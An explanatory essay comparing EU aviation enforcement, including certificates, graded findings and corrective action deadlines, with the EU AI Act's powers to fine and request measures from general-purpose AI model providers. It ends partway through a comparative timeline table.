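# Aviation enforcement findings and the EU AI Act's sanctions for general-purpose AI providers

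## Enforcement with a certificate and enforcement without one

Under European Union law, an airline needs an authority's permission to carry paying passengers, and the authority can later restrict or revoke that permission. Developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots, can offer them in the EU without permission, so the European Commission, which supervises these companies under the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), has no licence to revoke. It can fine them and request that they restrict or withdraw a model.

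### The air operator certificate

Commercial air transport means carrying passengers, cargo or mail for payment or other valuable consideration. Luxembourg's aviation authority, the DAC, tells applicants that this requires both an air operator certificate and an operating licence. The licence depends on a valid certificate, so an airline that loses its certificate cannot continue these flights on the licence alone.

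The legal basis is Article 30 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the EU's main aviation safety law. The authority issues the certificate only after the applicant has demonstrated that it complies with the operating rules. The certificate specifies the operator's privileges, meaning the kinds of flying it may do. If the holder stops complying, the authority may limit, suspend or revoke the certificate.

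The competent authority is the body that certifies an aviation organisation and then oversees it. For an airline, this is normally a national body in the country where the airline has its principal place of business. A member state can transfer the job to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which issues the certificate on that state's behalf, as EASA's *5 phases to an AOC* (2024) explains.

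*ORO.AOC.100 Application for an air operator certificate* (2020), the version of the EU rule that the United Kingdom kept after Brexit, requires an applicant to describe its planned operation, aircraft and management system, name its accountable manager (the executive who answers for the whole operation) and supply its operations manual. A management system is an organisation's arrangement for staying safe and following the rules. It consists of people with defined responsibilities, written procedures, a method for finding and controlling hazards, and internal checks that staff follow the procedures. The authority must also have a management system, with enough qualified staff and its own internal audits.

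The authority then checks what the applicant has described. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *AMC1 ARO.GEN.310(a) Initial certification procedure*, the CAA should assess the management system, review the manual and audit the operator at its own premises. It should also require at least one demonstration flight, flown as if it were commercial, or inspect the operator in flight at the earliest opportunity.

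The certificate is one of several permissions. EUR-Lex's consolidated text of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 has separate articles on the design of an aircraft type, each individual aircraft, the organisations that build and maintain aircraft, and the staff who release an aircraft after maintenance. Each generally needs its own certificate, approval or licence. For some activities, depending on their nature and risk, an operator may only have to make a declaration, a written statement on its own responsibility that it meets the requirements, but airlines do not have this option.

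Once the authority has issued a certificate, it must oversee the holder, which the regulation defines as verifying "on a continuous basis" that the holder still meets the requirements behind the certificate. Under the 2019 text of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012), which contains the detailed rules, the authority plans its audits and inspections, including unannounced ones, in cycles of no more than 24 months. It can shorten the cycle if an operator's safety performance has declined, or extend it to 36 months if the operator manages its hazards well, keeps control of changes, has received no finding of the most serious level and has made every correction on time. It can extend the cycle to 48 months if the operator also has an approved system for continuously reporting on its own safety and compliance.

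The certificate has no expiry date. However, some changes to the operation need the authority's approval in advance, and the authority must verify compliance again before approving them.

### General-purpose models and their providers

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, are the typical example. The provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market, whether for payment or for free.

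Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, this generally includes building the model into the provider's own product and offering that product to the public. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU, which must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market (Article 54, reproduced in RGPD's *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*).

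The provider must make that appointment before releasing the model, but it does not have to apply for or receive official approval. It still has legal duties when it releases the model, and some of them reach back into development. A provider that ignores these duties breaks the law from the first day, even though nobody has checked its compliance.

The AI Act imposes additional duties on providers of the most capable models because of systemic risk. This is the risk that a model's high-impact capabilities will cause large-scale harm, which can spread through the many products that depend on the model. The Commission's examples include a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and the loss of control over a model that acts autonomously.

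The main test is the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. In its 2025 guidance, the Commission put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops, and it can designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as the model's capabilities or number of users.

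The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the test, or of the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so the second date can fall before training has finished. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the extra duties apply. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

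This notification contains less than even an aviation declaration, in which an operator states that it complies with the safety requirements. The provider has to show only that its model is large or capable enough to fall under the stricter rules. Article 52 sets no waiting period, and the provider need not wait for the Commission's reply before releasing the model.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

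The substantive duties are in three articles of the AI Act:

- Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.
- Article 54 adds the EU representative for providers from outside the Union.
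- Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* exempts providers from its two documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

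These duties are broad and do not specify, for example, which tests an engineer should run to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts led the drafting, around a thousand stakeholders took part, and the final version was published by the time the duties began, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request).

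A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, whereas one that follows the Code has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but no such presumption. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, a provider of a systemic-risk model that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Code is therefore a poor equivalent of a certificate. A company joins it by signing, and the signature does not establish that an official has examined the model and found it in order.

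### The timetable

The duties of general-purpose AI providers took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which covers fines for their providers, did not yet apply (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor, confirms that the Commission's powers to investigate providers and enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026.

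The procedural rules entered into force eight days later, on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission had adopted them on 20 July 2026 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They govern how it evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the rules apply only from 2 August 2027, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act. In December 2026, the Commission has held its powers for four months and can use them over newer models, while older ones are still in their transition period.

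The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles day-to-day supervision, while the Commission itself makes formal decisions. During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risk. It still prefers to use these dialogues first. "In one important way, nothing changes in August," the Commission wrote in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, adding that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

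### Who has to act

An airline may not operate until the aviation authority permits it, whereas a provider may keep a general-purpose model on sale unless the Commission stops it. If the authority does not act on a new airline's application, the airline stays grounded while still paying for aircraft and crew, so it has every reason to answer questions quickly and in full. If the Commission does not examine a new model, the model stays on sale. A provider under investigation therefore loses nothing by replying slowly unless the Commission takes a further step.

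Even similar paperwork reaches the two regulators at different times. An airline submits its operations manual when it applies for a certificate, and an inspector reads the manual before the airline carries passengers. A provider must also write technical documentation for its model, but submits it to the AI Office only on request.

The contrast is weaker once an airline is in business, because its certificate has no expiry date and it also keeps operating until somebody intervenes. But its authority must inspect it on a fixed cycle, and the airline must seek approval before making certain changes. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act set no inspection cycle. A provider must keep its documentation current, but neither article requires it to seek approval for a new version of a model.

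The Commission can learn about a model before its release. It can be notified while the model is still in training, and the AI Office expects to begin discussions with providers of systemic-risk models early in development. After release, the Commission receives reports of serious incidents. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission about the provider through a channel it describes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, including access to its source code and weights (the numerical values learned in training). It may therefore know a great deal about a model, but it still has to decide whether to use that information.

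The burden of proof does not always fall on the Commission. A provider must substantiate any claim that its very large model poses no systemic risk, and a provider that stays outside the Code must show that its own methods are adequate. If a provider fails to persuade the Commission on either point, its model can still stay on the market unless the Commission separately acts to restrict it. Before fining the provider, the Commission must set out its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. By contrast, an aviation authority that is not satisfied with an applicant can withhold the certificate, and the airline cannot start operating.

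## Grading a breach

An aviation inspector who discovers that an airline has broken a rule must decide how serious the breach is, because the authority's next step depends on it. The authority records the breach as a finding, a formal written statement of non-compliance, and assigns it one of two levels of severity. The AI Act has no comparable scale for breaches by providers of general-purpose models.

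### Level 1 and level 2

The scale for airlines is in rule ARO.GEN.350 of Regulation (EU) No 965/2012. The text on EUR-Lex, as adopted in 2012, sets these tests:

- **Level 1:** a significant non-compliance that lowers safety or seriously hazards flight safety.
- **Level 2:** any non-compliance that could lower safety or hazard flight safety.

Later versions keep both tests. The UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* extends them to operators that work under a declaration. EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…*, a proposed amendment, mainly updates the wording, for example by changing "hazards" to "endangers".

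The inspector therefore considers both the size of the breach and its effect. For level 2, a possible effect on safety is enough. For level 1, the breach must be significant and must already have reduced safety or put flights in serious danger. Florin Necula, a maintenance manager and licensed aircraft engineer, gives typical examples of level 1: a systemic failure of the management system, the use of unapproved procedures, and missing or falsified records.

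An authority can issue a finding when an organisation breaches the law, its own procedures and manuals, or the terms of its certificate. For example, an airline can receive a finding for ignoring a limit in its manual even if that limit is stricter than the law requires.

Read literally, the airline rule assigns no level to a breach that could not affect safety. The rule for maintenance organisations covers every breach. Its UK version, the CAA's *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations*, classes every non-compliance that is not level 1 as level 2.

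Under ARO.GEN.350, the authority must have a system for analysing the safety significance of findings. Once the test for a finding is met, it must issue the finding, notify the organisation in writing and request a correction. After a level 1 finding, it must immediately prohibit or limit activities, and it cannot lengthen the inspection cycle for the next 24 months. After a level 2 finding, it gives the organisation a period to make the correction.

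### Breaches that are always level 1

The rule lists four cases that are level 1 in every instance:

- The organisation fails to give the authority access to its facilities during normal operating hours, after two written requests.
- It obtained its certificate, or kept it valid, by falsifying documents.
- There is evidence of malpractice or fraudulent use of the certificate.
- It has no accountable manager.

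If an airline shuts inspectors out, falsifies its documents or has no accountable manager, the inspector does not have to show that any flight became less safe. When inspectors are shut out or documents are falsified, the authority can no longer tell whether the airline is safe. Without an accountable manager, nobody answers for the whole operation or can attend the meetings that the authority must hold with that manager in every inspection cycle.

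The general level 1 test differs for organisations that design aircraft. In the UK, the CAA's *21.B.433 Findings and corrective actions; observations* requires a "severe non-compliance" that may lead to uncontrolled non-compliances and to a potential unsafe condition. This test covers more distant consequences than the one for airlines, which makes sense because a design error may appear only later, in aircraft that other companies build and fly. A model developer is in a similar position, since other companies build products on its model.

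### Observations

Some aviation rules add a step below level 2, called an observation. Under the UK version of the maintenance rule, the authority may issue one when something works poorly without breaking a rule, when it could lead to a breach, or when the inspector suggests a safety improvement. The authority must send the observation in writing and keep a record of it, but the rule sets no deadline for acting on it. The heading of the corresponding EU rule, as reproduced by the aviation training company Sassofia (2023), also includes observations. ARO.GEN.350 does not provide for observations, and EASA's draft would not add them.

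### How grades fall in practice

Ramp inspections show how inspectors distribute grades across thousands of cases. In these inspections, they check aircraft on the ground after landing, including aircraft whose operators another country oversees. They grade what they find on a separate scale of three categories, which runs in the opposite direction from the levels, so category 3 is the most serious and category 1 the least.

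According to EASA's *2025 output of the EU RAMP Inspection Programme* (2026), inspectors from 48 states carried out 10,683 inspections in 2025 and recorded 9,844 findings.

| Category | Influence on safety | Findings in 2025 | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 4,754 | 48% | A missing fastener with minor influence on safety |
| 2 | Significant | 3,048 | 31% | No evidence that anyone identified or monitored a significant defect |
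| 3 | Major | 2,042 | 21% | Cargo not correctly secured |

The average inspection covered about 44 items and produced 0.92 findings. EASA's item-by-item table adds up to 10,099 findings, 255 more than the headline total, so the counts for particular defects are approximate.

A finding's category depends on what the defect could cause, so some defects that seem trivial are in category 3. Inspectors recorded 103 category 3 findings for service trolleys with defective brakes, presumably because a loose trolley can injure people or block an aisle. By contrast, about 90% of findings on the general external condition of aircraft were in category 1.

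EASA provides standard descriptions of defects, so inspectors do not have to devise a grade for each one. Inspectors used these descriptions for 87% of the findings EASA analysed and wrote their own for the rest. The standard descriptions still leave room for judgement. For example, an inspector who finds a loose or missing fastener on secondary structure has to decide whether its influence on safety is minor (category 1) or significant (category 2).

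For category 2 and 3 findings from a ramp inspection, the inspecting authority informs the operator's own authority, which can then deal with the breach under its own rules. The ramp inspection category does not automatically become a finding level under ARO.GEN.350.

### What the AI Act has instead of grades

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* lists four kinds of conduct for which the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose model:

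- (a) infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- (b) failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- (c) failing to comply with a measure the Commission has requested under Article 93;
- (d) failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

This list sorts breaches by type, not by severity. All four types carry the same maximum fine, and point (a) covers everything from a missing line in a document to a complete failure to assess systemic risk. The list does not mention a provider's own procedures, so a company that ignores its internal safety policy can be fined only if it also breaches the Act or fails to comply with a request from the Commission.

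Both systems penalise refused access and false information, but define them differently. The aviation rule covers falsified documents used to obtain or keep a certificate, while the AI Act also covers incomplete information if the provider was negligent. Under the aviation rule, refusing access automatically becomes a level 1 breach after two written requests, whereas Article 101 doesn't specify a number. The aviation rule also covers fraudulent use of a certificate, which has no counterpart for general-purpose AI providers because they have no certificate to misuse. Article 101's list does not mention a missing accountable manager.

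Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of an infringement when it sets the amount of a fine, and it must take the provider's commitments into account. An airline learns the grade of its breach earlier, when the authority notifies it of the finding and before any penalty. A provider has no equivalent grade to consult while it decides how urgently to correct the problem.

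The Commission can fine a provider only if it also establishes that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The general tests for level 1 and level 2 aviation findings don't require intent or negligence, so an honest mistake by a careful airline can still lead to a level 1 finding if it lowers safety enough.

The nearest thing to a severity threshold is Article 93(1)(b), which allows the European Commission to request measures to mitigate a risk if its evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Article 93 does not define "serious" or "substantiated".

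This threshold measures how dangerous the model is, whereas an aviation level measures how serious a breach is. A provider could follow every rule and still have a model that raises serious concern. If a provider neglected its duties for a model that turned out to be harmless, the Commission could still impose a fine but would have no basis for a request under this provision.

### Four invented breaches

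Suppose a provider of a model with systemic risk commits four breaches. It updates its technical documentation a month after releasing a new version. Its risk assessment covers chemical weapons thoroughly but omits loss of control. It learns of a serious incident and does not report it. It refuses to give the Commission access to the model for evaluation.

The table compares the grade an aviation inspector would probably give with the response under the AI Act. In all four cases, the Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if it considers this necessary and appropriate.

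| Breach | Likely aviation grade | Basis for a fine | Other measure the Commission may request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late document | Level 2 | Article 101(1)(a) | Compliance with Article 53 |
| Weak risk assessment | Level 2, possibly level 1 | Article 101(1)(a) | Mitigation, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern |
| Missed incident report | Level 2, or level 1 if the danger is serious and continues | Article 101(1)(a) | Mitigation, on the same condition |
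| Refused model access | Level 1 after two written requests | Article 101(1)(d) | Mitigation, on the same condition |

The late document has a close parallel in the ramp data, where inspectors recorded an out-of-date operations or flight manual 87 times as category 2, the middle category. Under ARO.GEN.350, the airline rule, the late update would be level 2 if someone relying on the old version could make an unsafe decision. If the changes had no bearing on safety, the late update would have no level under that rule but would still be level 2 under the maintenance rule.

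The weak risk assessment is the hardest to grade. An inspector applying the airline rule could easily conclude that the omission might lower safety, which is enough for level 2. Whether it has already lowered safety depends on how the model behaves in situations the provider never tested. Under the test for aircraft designers, the same omission could be level 1 because it may lead to an unsafe condition. If the provider had omitted loss of control from its assessments of all its models, the inspector might also treat this as a systemic failure of its management system, which Necula gives as an example of level 1.

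Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for a weak risk assessment, but it can request mitigation only if an evaluation raises serious concern. It may therefore have to test for a risk that the provider left out of the assessment before it can request mitigation.

Ramp inspectors recorded 221 category 2 findings for known defects that nobody had reported or assessed, which again suggests that a missed incident report belongs in the middle of the scale. Oddly, Article 93(1)(a) of the AI Act does not cover this breach. It lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but the duty to report serious incidents is in Article 55. The Commission can instead demand information about the incident, and may fine the provider separately if it does not answer.

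The two systems differ most over refused access. An airline that still refuses after two written requests receives a level 1 finding, and the authority must immediately prohibit or limit its activities. The Commission may fine an AI provider that refuses access, but it does not have to. Refusing may even help the provider for a while, because a request for mitigation depends on an evaluation, which the Commission cannot carry out thoroughly without access.

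### Grades or discretion

Grades make enforcement more predictable. An airline that receives a level 2 finding knows it has a limited period to correct the breach, and the finding will become level 1 if it doesn't. A provider that receives a complaint from the AI Office about its risk assessment cannot tell from Articles 93 and 101 whether to expect further talks, a formal request or a fine, so it may reasonably wait to find out.

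Published grades also help authorities treat companies equally. An authority that finds a breach by another country's airline must inform that country's authority and state the level of the finding, which gives both a common measure of its seriousness. This argument is weaker for general-purpose models because the Commission is their only enforcer and doesn't need to align dozens of national inspectors. It must still treat providers equally, but outsiders will find it difficult to check whether it does without published grades.

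Another advantage of the aviation system is that an authority must act after a level 1 finding, and breaks the rule itself if it does nothing. The AI Act leaves the choice to the Commission, which "may" request measures under Article 93 and "may" impose fines under Article 101. If the Commission hesitates over a large provider, neither article obliges it to explain why.

The main argument for discretion is that nobody has a settled way to measure the risk from an AI model. A ramp inspector can see that cargo is loose and look up the category for that finding. There is no comparable catalogue for omissions in a risk assessment, and the same omission may be harmless for one model and dangerous for a more capable one. If the Commission fixed grades now, it might have to apply them long after better tests had shown them to be wrong.

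Companies can also exploit fixed categories. An airline that knows the access rule can refuse the first written request without triggering an automatic level 1 finding, and use the delay to prepare for the inspectors. An inspector who is reluctant to disrupt an airline may be tempted to grade a serious breach as level 2, because a level 1 finding requires immediate action. EASA's figures do not show whether or how often this happens.

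Aviation inspectors still have discretion, however, because they must interpret words such as "significant" and "seriously". Some rules also allow flexibility even after a serious finding. For air traffic services, the authority can let the service continue while the provider corrects the problem if immediate mitigation leaves little or no additional safety risk (Sassofia, 2024).

Uncertainty about AI risk is a good reason not to grade weak risk assessments yet. It is a much weaker reason not to grade refused access and false information, because the Commission does not need to measure how dangerous a model is to establish whether the provider opened it to evaluators or whether a document was false. Aviation rules treat these breaches as level 1 without requiring proof of danger. The Commission could publish a similar policy within its existing discretion, such as opening formal proceedings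 whenever a provider refuses a second written request for access.

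## Getting a breach corrected within a time limit

For a level 2 finding, an aviation authority expects the organisation to propose a correction and gives it a limited time to carry it out. If the organisation misses the deadline, the finding becomes level 1. The AI Act has no comparable sequence. The Commission can ask a provider for information, talk to it, request measures and make the provider's commitments binding, but the Commission decides whether and when to take each step.

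### From the finding to the correction

Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, quotes the EU rule for companies that manage the airworthiness of aircraft. A company that receives a finding must identify the root causes of the breach and the factors that contributed to it, define a corrective action plan, and demonstrate to the authority's satisfaction that it has carried out the plan.

A corrective action plan describes what caused the breach, and how and by when the organisation will remedy it. Balloonwiki, which reproduces EASA's guidance for balloon operators, defines corrective action as eliminating or mitigating the root causes so that the breach does not recur. If a mechanic has used an out-of-date manual, replacing it removes the immediate defect. But if nobody at the company is responsible for distributing new versions, the same breach will happen after the next revision.

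The CAA's *GM1 CAMO.A.150 Findings* advises organisations to focus their analysis mainly on why a breach occurred rather than on finding a culprit, and warns that looking at a single event or a simple chain of causes may miss part of the problem. Bentley (2023), writing for the training company Sofema Aviation Services, recommends that the organisation formally accept the finding and then set out its root causes, the contributing factors, the immediate fix and the steps to prevent a repeat. The reply should end with a completion date.

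The authority accepts the plan if it is sufficient to correct the breach. Under guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, companies that design or build aircraft should submit the plan for acceptance before they carry it out, although some problems need immediate action. The authority can therefore reject a superficial remedy before the company has spent months on it.

The authority may initially allow no more than three months to correct a level 2 finding. This limit is in the UK CAA's version of the airline rule, ARO.GEN.350, and in the EU rule for maintenance organisations, which Bentley reproduces. The authority can set a shorter period if the nature of the finding warrants it.

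The three months start when the authority communicates the finding in writing, as the CAA's *GM2 ARO.GEN.350(d) Findings and corrective actions* confirms for airlines. Any time an airline spends on its analysis, or on arguing about the plan, therefore counts towards the three months. At the end of the period, the authority may grant an extension only if it has agreed a satisfactory corrective action plan with the organisation. The rule sets no maximum length for an extension, so a difficult correction can lawfully take much longer than three months.

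### When the deadline passes

If the organisation does not submit an acceptable plan or complete the correction in time, the authority must raise the finding to level 1 and immediately prohibit or limit activities, as it would for any other level 1 finding.

It is much easier for the authority to escalate an existing level 2 finding to level 1 than to justify level 1 from the start. An initial level 1 finding normally requires an inspector to show that the breach has lowered safety or seriously endangered flights, which the airline may dispute. For escalation, the inspector only has to show that the airline's plan to correct the breach was inadequate or that the deadline passed without a correction. A fairly modest breach can therefore lead to restrictions if the airline neglects it for long enough.

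Escalation also gives the airline a reason to act promptly, since it knows from the day it receives the finding what will happen if it does nothing. The inspector does not have to persuade a reluctant superior that the airline deserves tougher treatment, because the rule already requires it.

An authority can still make the deadline less strict by granting a generous extension or accepting a weak plan, and it can close a finding too early. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found early closures when auditing the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) oversight of American Airlines, according to Aviation Week's *Inspector General Report Faults FAA Maintenance Oversight Process*. The auditors examined 185 maintenance problems that had led to 394 corrective actions. Inspectors had closed at least 20 of those actions before the airline finished them. Five of the 18 inspectors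 interviewed said they had no formal training in root-cause analysis. US inspectors work under different rules, but European authorities also depend on inspectors to judge whether a plan deals with the root cause.

### The FAA's compliance programme

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced a policy of preferring correction to punishment in 2015. The current version, *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022), attributes some breaches to flawed procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding or diminished skills. For these, the FAA considers training or better procedures more effective than a penalty, and it calls such a response a compliance action.

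The conditions are in the enforcement order that the FAA (2022) wrote for its staff. The person or company must be both willing and able to comply:

- **Willing** can mean accepting responsibility, sharing information openly and promptly making the correction or agreeing to a plan for it.
- **Able** can mean having the staff, money, time, equipment and technical knowledge that the correction requires.

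If a compliance action would not work, the FAA can issue a warning notice or a letter of correction, which records what the company has agreed to do and by when. The most severe option is legal enforcement, such as a civil penalty or the suspension of a certificate. Staff must refer a case to the FAA's lawyers if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created an unacceptable risk, if the law requires enforcement, or if the company failed to complete the agreed correction.

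The last of these conditions resembles the European escalation, but it is less automatic. The lawyers still evaluate the case before starting any action, and in unusual circumstances an executive can withhold it from them by explaining in writing why legal action would serve no purpose. The FAA also distinguishes between a company that does not carry out the agreed correction and one that carries it out without success, and the second may get another chance.

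The FAA can lose legal options while it waits for a company to correct a breach. It must generally begin punitive action against a certificate within six months of the breach, and most civil penalty cases within two years. Staff must therefore track these limits while the company makes its correction, and may need the company's agreement to extend them.

The programme led the FAA to punish much less often. An FAA official quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that enforcement actions fell by 76% over 30 months. This figure does not measure whether companies complied more.

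The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, criticised the FAA in *Aviation Safety* (2020) because only three of the eight FAA offices concerned had started to evaluate the programme's effects and three others had no plans to. It also cited an inspector general's finding that the FAA had let one airline fly for nearly two years even though many of its aircraft did not comply with weight and balance rules. The FAA has since carried out annual assessments, and the GAO closed its last recommendation after receiving evidence of them in May 2025.

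Other critics consider the approach too lenient. After a near-collision in Chicago, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that pilots who disobey air traffic controllers should lose their licences. In Aviation Week's *Point Of Law*, the aviation lawyer Kent Jackson replied that harsh enforcement does not promote safety and would require more inspectors and lawyers. An FAA bulletin of 21 January 2026 has since restricted the policy for drones by making legal enforcement mandatory for certain operations (FAA, 2026). The bulletin followed a presidential order aimed at flights that endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions or further another crime.

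The AI Office also prefers dialogue, but the AI Act does not limit dialogue to providers that are willing and able to comply, or require the Office to abandon it when a correction fails. The Office is also in a weaker position if the provider is uncooperative. According to its order, the FAA has fewer options against people without certificates. It can suspend a certificate holder's privileges for refusing an inspection until the inspection takes place, but it has to use a subpoena or an inspection warrant against anyone else.

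### Requests, dialogue and commitments under the AI Act

The Commission will often begin by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline for the reply, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This deadline is for supplying the information, not for correcting the breach. If the information is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model.

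The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests information or measures. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Office may also do so before requesting access to a model. The dialogue is optional, and the Act sets no time limit for it.

Under Article 93(1), the Commission can then request that the provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised enough concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

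If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk, the European Commission may make that commitment binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. This procedure is also the closest equivalent to an accepted corrective action plan, since the company designs the remedy and the regulator decides whether it is good enough. However, Article 93(3) does not require the provider to identify a root cause or set a completion date, so the Commission would have to insist on both before accepting the offer.

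Under Article 6(2) of its implementing regulation, the European Commission may reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments. It may also do so if measures prove ineffective, if the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. If the Commission accepted the commitments before opening formal proceedings, there would be none to reopen, and it would have to open proceedings for the first time.

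The law is also unclear about whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a commitment alone. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure the Commission has requested under Article 93, but a commitment begins as the provider's offer. The implementing regulation refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments. This may mean that the Commission regards commitments as requested measures, or it may be a mistaken reference to Article 93(1). If breaking a commitment is not itself grounds for a fine, the Commission would have to prove that the provider also infringed one of its duties under the Act.

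Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation sets a general deadline for correcting a breach. The Commission sets deadlines case by case, taking into account the provider's right to be heard and the need to proceed efficiently. It can extend a deadline if the provider gives good reasons before the deadline expires. Missing a deadline may expose the provider to a fine. Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but each step requires a new Commission decision.

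The Commission has more time than the FAA. Under the implementing regulation, it can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and for a continuing breach the five years start only when the breach ends. An invitation to a structured dialogue or a request for information restarts the period, although the total may not normally exceed ten years. A provider therefore cannot escape a fine by prolonging the talks for a few months, but it can delay the correction.

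### The omission of Article 55

Article 93(1)(a) refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments to the Act, still omits Article 55 from this provision.

Read literally, the provision lets the Commission request that a provider complete its copyright policy, but not that it redo an inadequate assessment of systemic risk.

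The drafters may have had a reason for leaving out Article 55, since they did include it in Article 91. Article 93(1)(b) deals separately with systemic risk and requires an evaluation first, perhaps because judging a risk assessment is harder than checking whether a document exists. But this explanation does not fit all of Article 55. The Commission often does not need to evaluate the model to establish that a provider failed to report an incident, and an evaluation may not reveal poor security in the provider's data centre.

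Several routes remain for a breach of Article 55:

- The Commission can request the provider's documentation under Article 91 and fine it for a false or incomplete answer.
- It can evaluate the model and request mitigation if the results raise serious and substantiated concern.
- It can accept binding commitments to mitigate a systemic risk.
- It can fine the provider for the infringement itself.
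- It can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, because this power is not tied to particular articles.
- In urgent cases, it can order interim measures if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

None of these measures is a simple request to correct the breach. The Commission can even request a model's withdrawal more readily than the milder step of mitigating its risks, because only a mitigation request depends on an evaluation. In practice, though, the Commission would find it hard to show that withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate" if a better risk assessment would have solved the problem.

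The omission also limits the Commission's grounds for a fine. If a provider ignores a request to comply with Article 53, the Commission can fine it for the original infringement or for ignoring the request. If a provider infringes Article 55, the Commission can fine it for ignoring a request only if the Commission was able to request mitigation or a market measure.

The Commission might instead rely on its general powers under Article 88, which gives it exclusive power to supervise and enforce the whole chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 55. A provider could reply that Article 93 lists the measures available and that a general power does not add to them. The provider's reading seems stronger for formal requests, although nothing prevents the AI Office from asking informally for a new risk assessment.

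Commentators have paid little attention to the problem. Christoph writes that the AI Office can require a provider to comply with its obligations, but does not mention that Article 93(1)(a) omits Article 55. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces a detailed commentary, but the first part covers only Chapter V of the Act, and Article 93 is in Chapter IX. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

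### One inadequate risk assessment, two timelines

Suppose an airline starts flying to a mountain airport. Its risk assessment covers engine failure but omits the strong downdraughts near the runway, and an inspector grades the omission as a level 2 finding. Suppose also that a provider releases a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and omits loss of control from its assessment. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, "including their sources" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*).

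In this example, both regulators send their first formal letter on 12 January 2027. The airline and the provider each propose a remedy but fail to complete it.

| Date in 2027 | System | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Aviation | The authority notifies the airline of the finding | Assumption |
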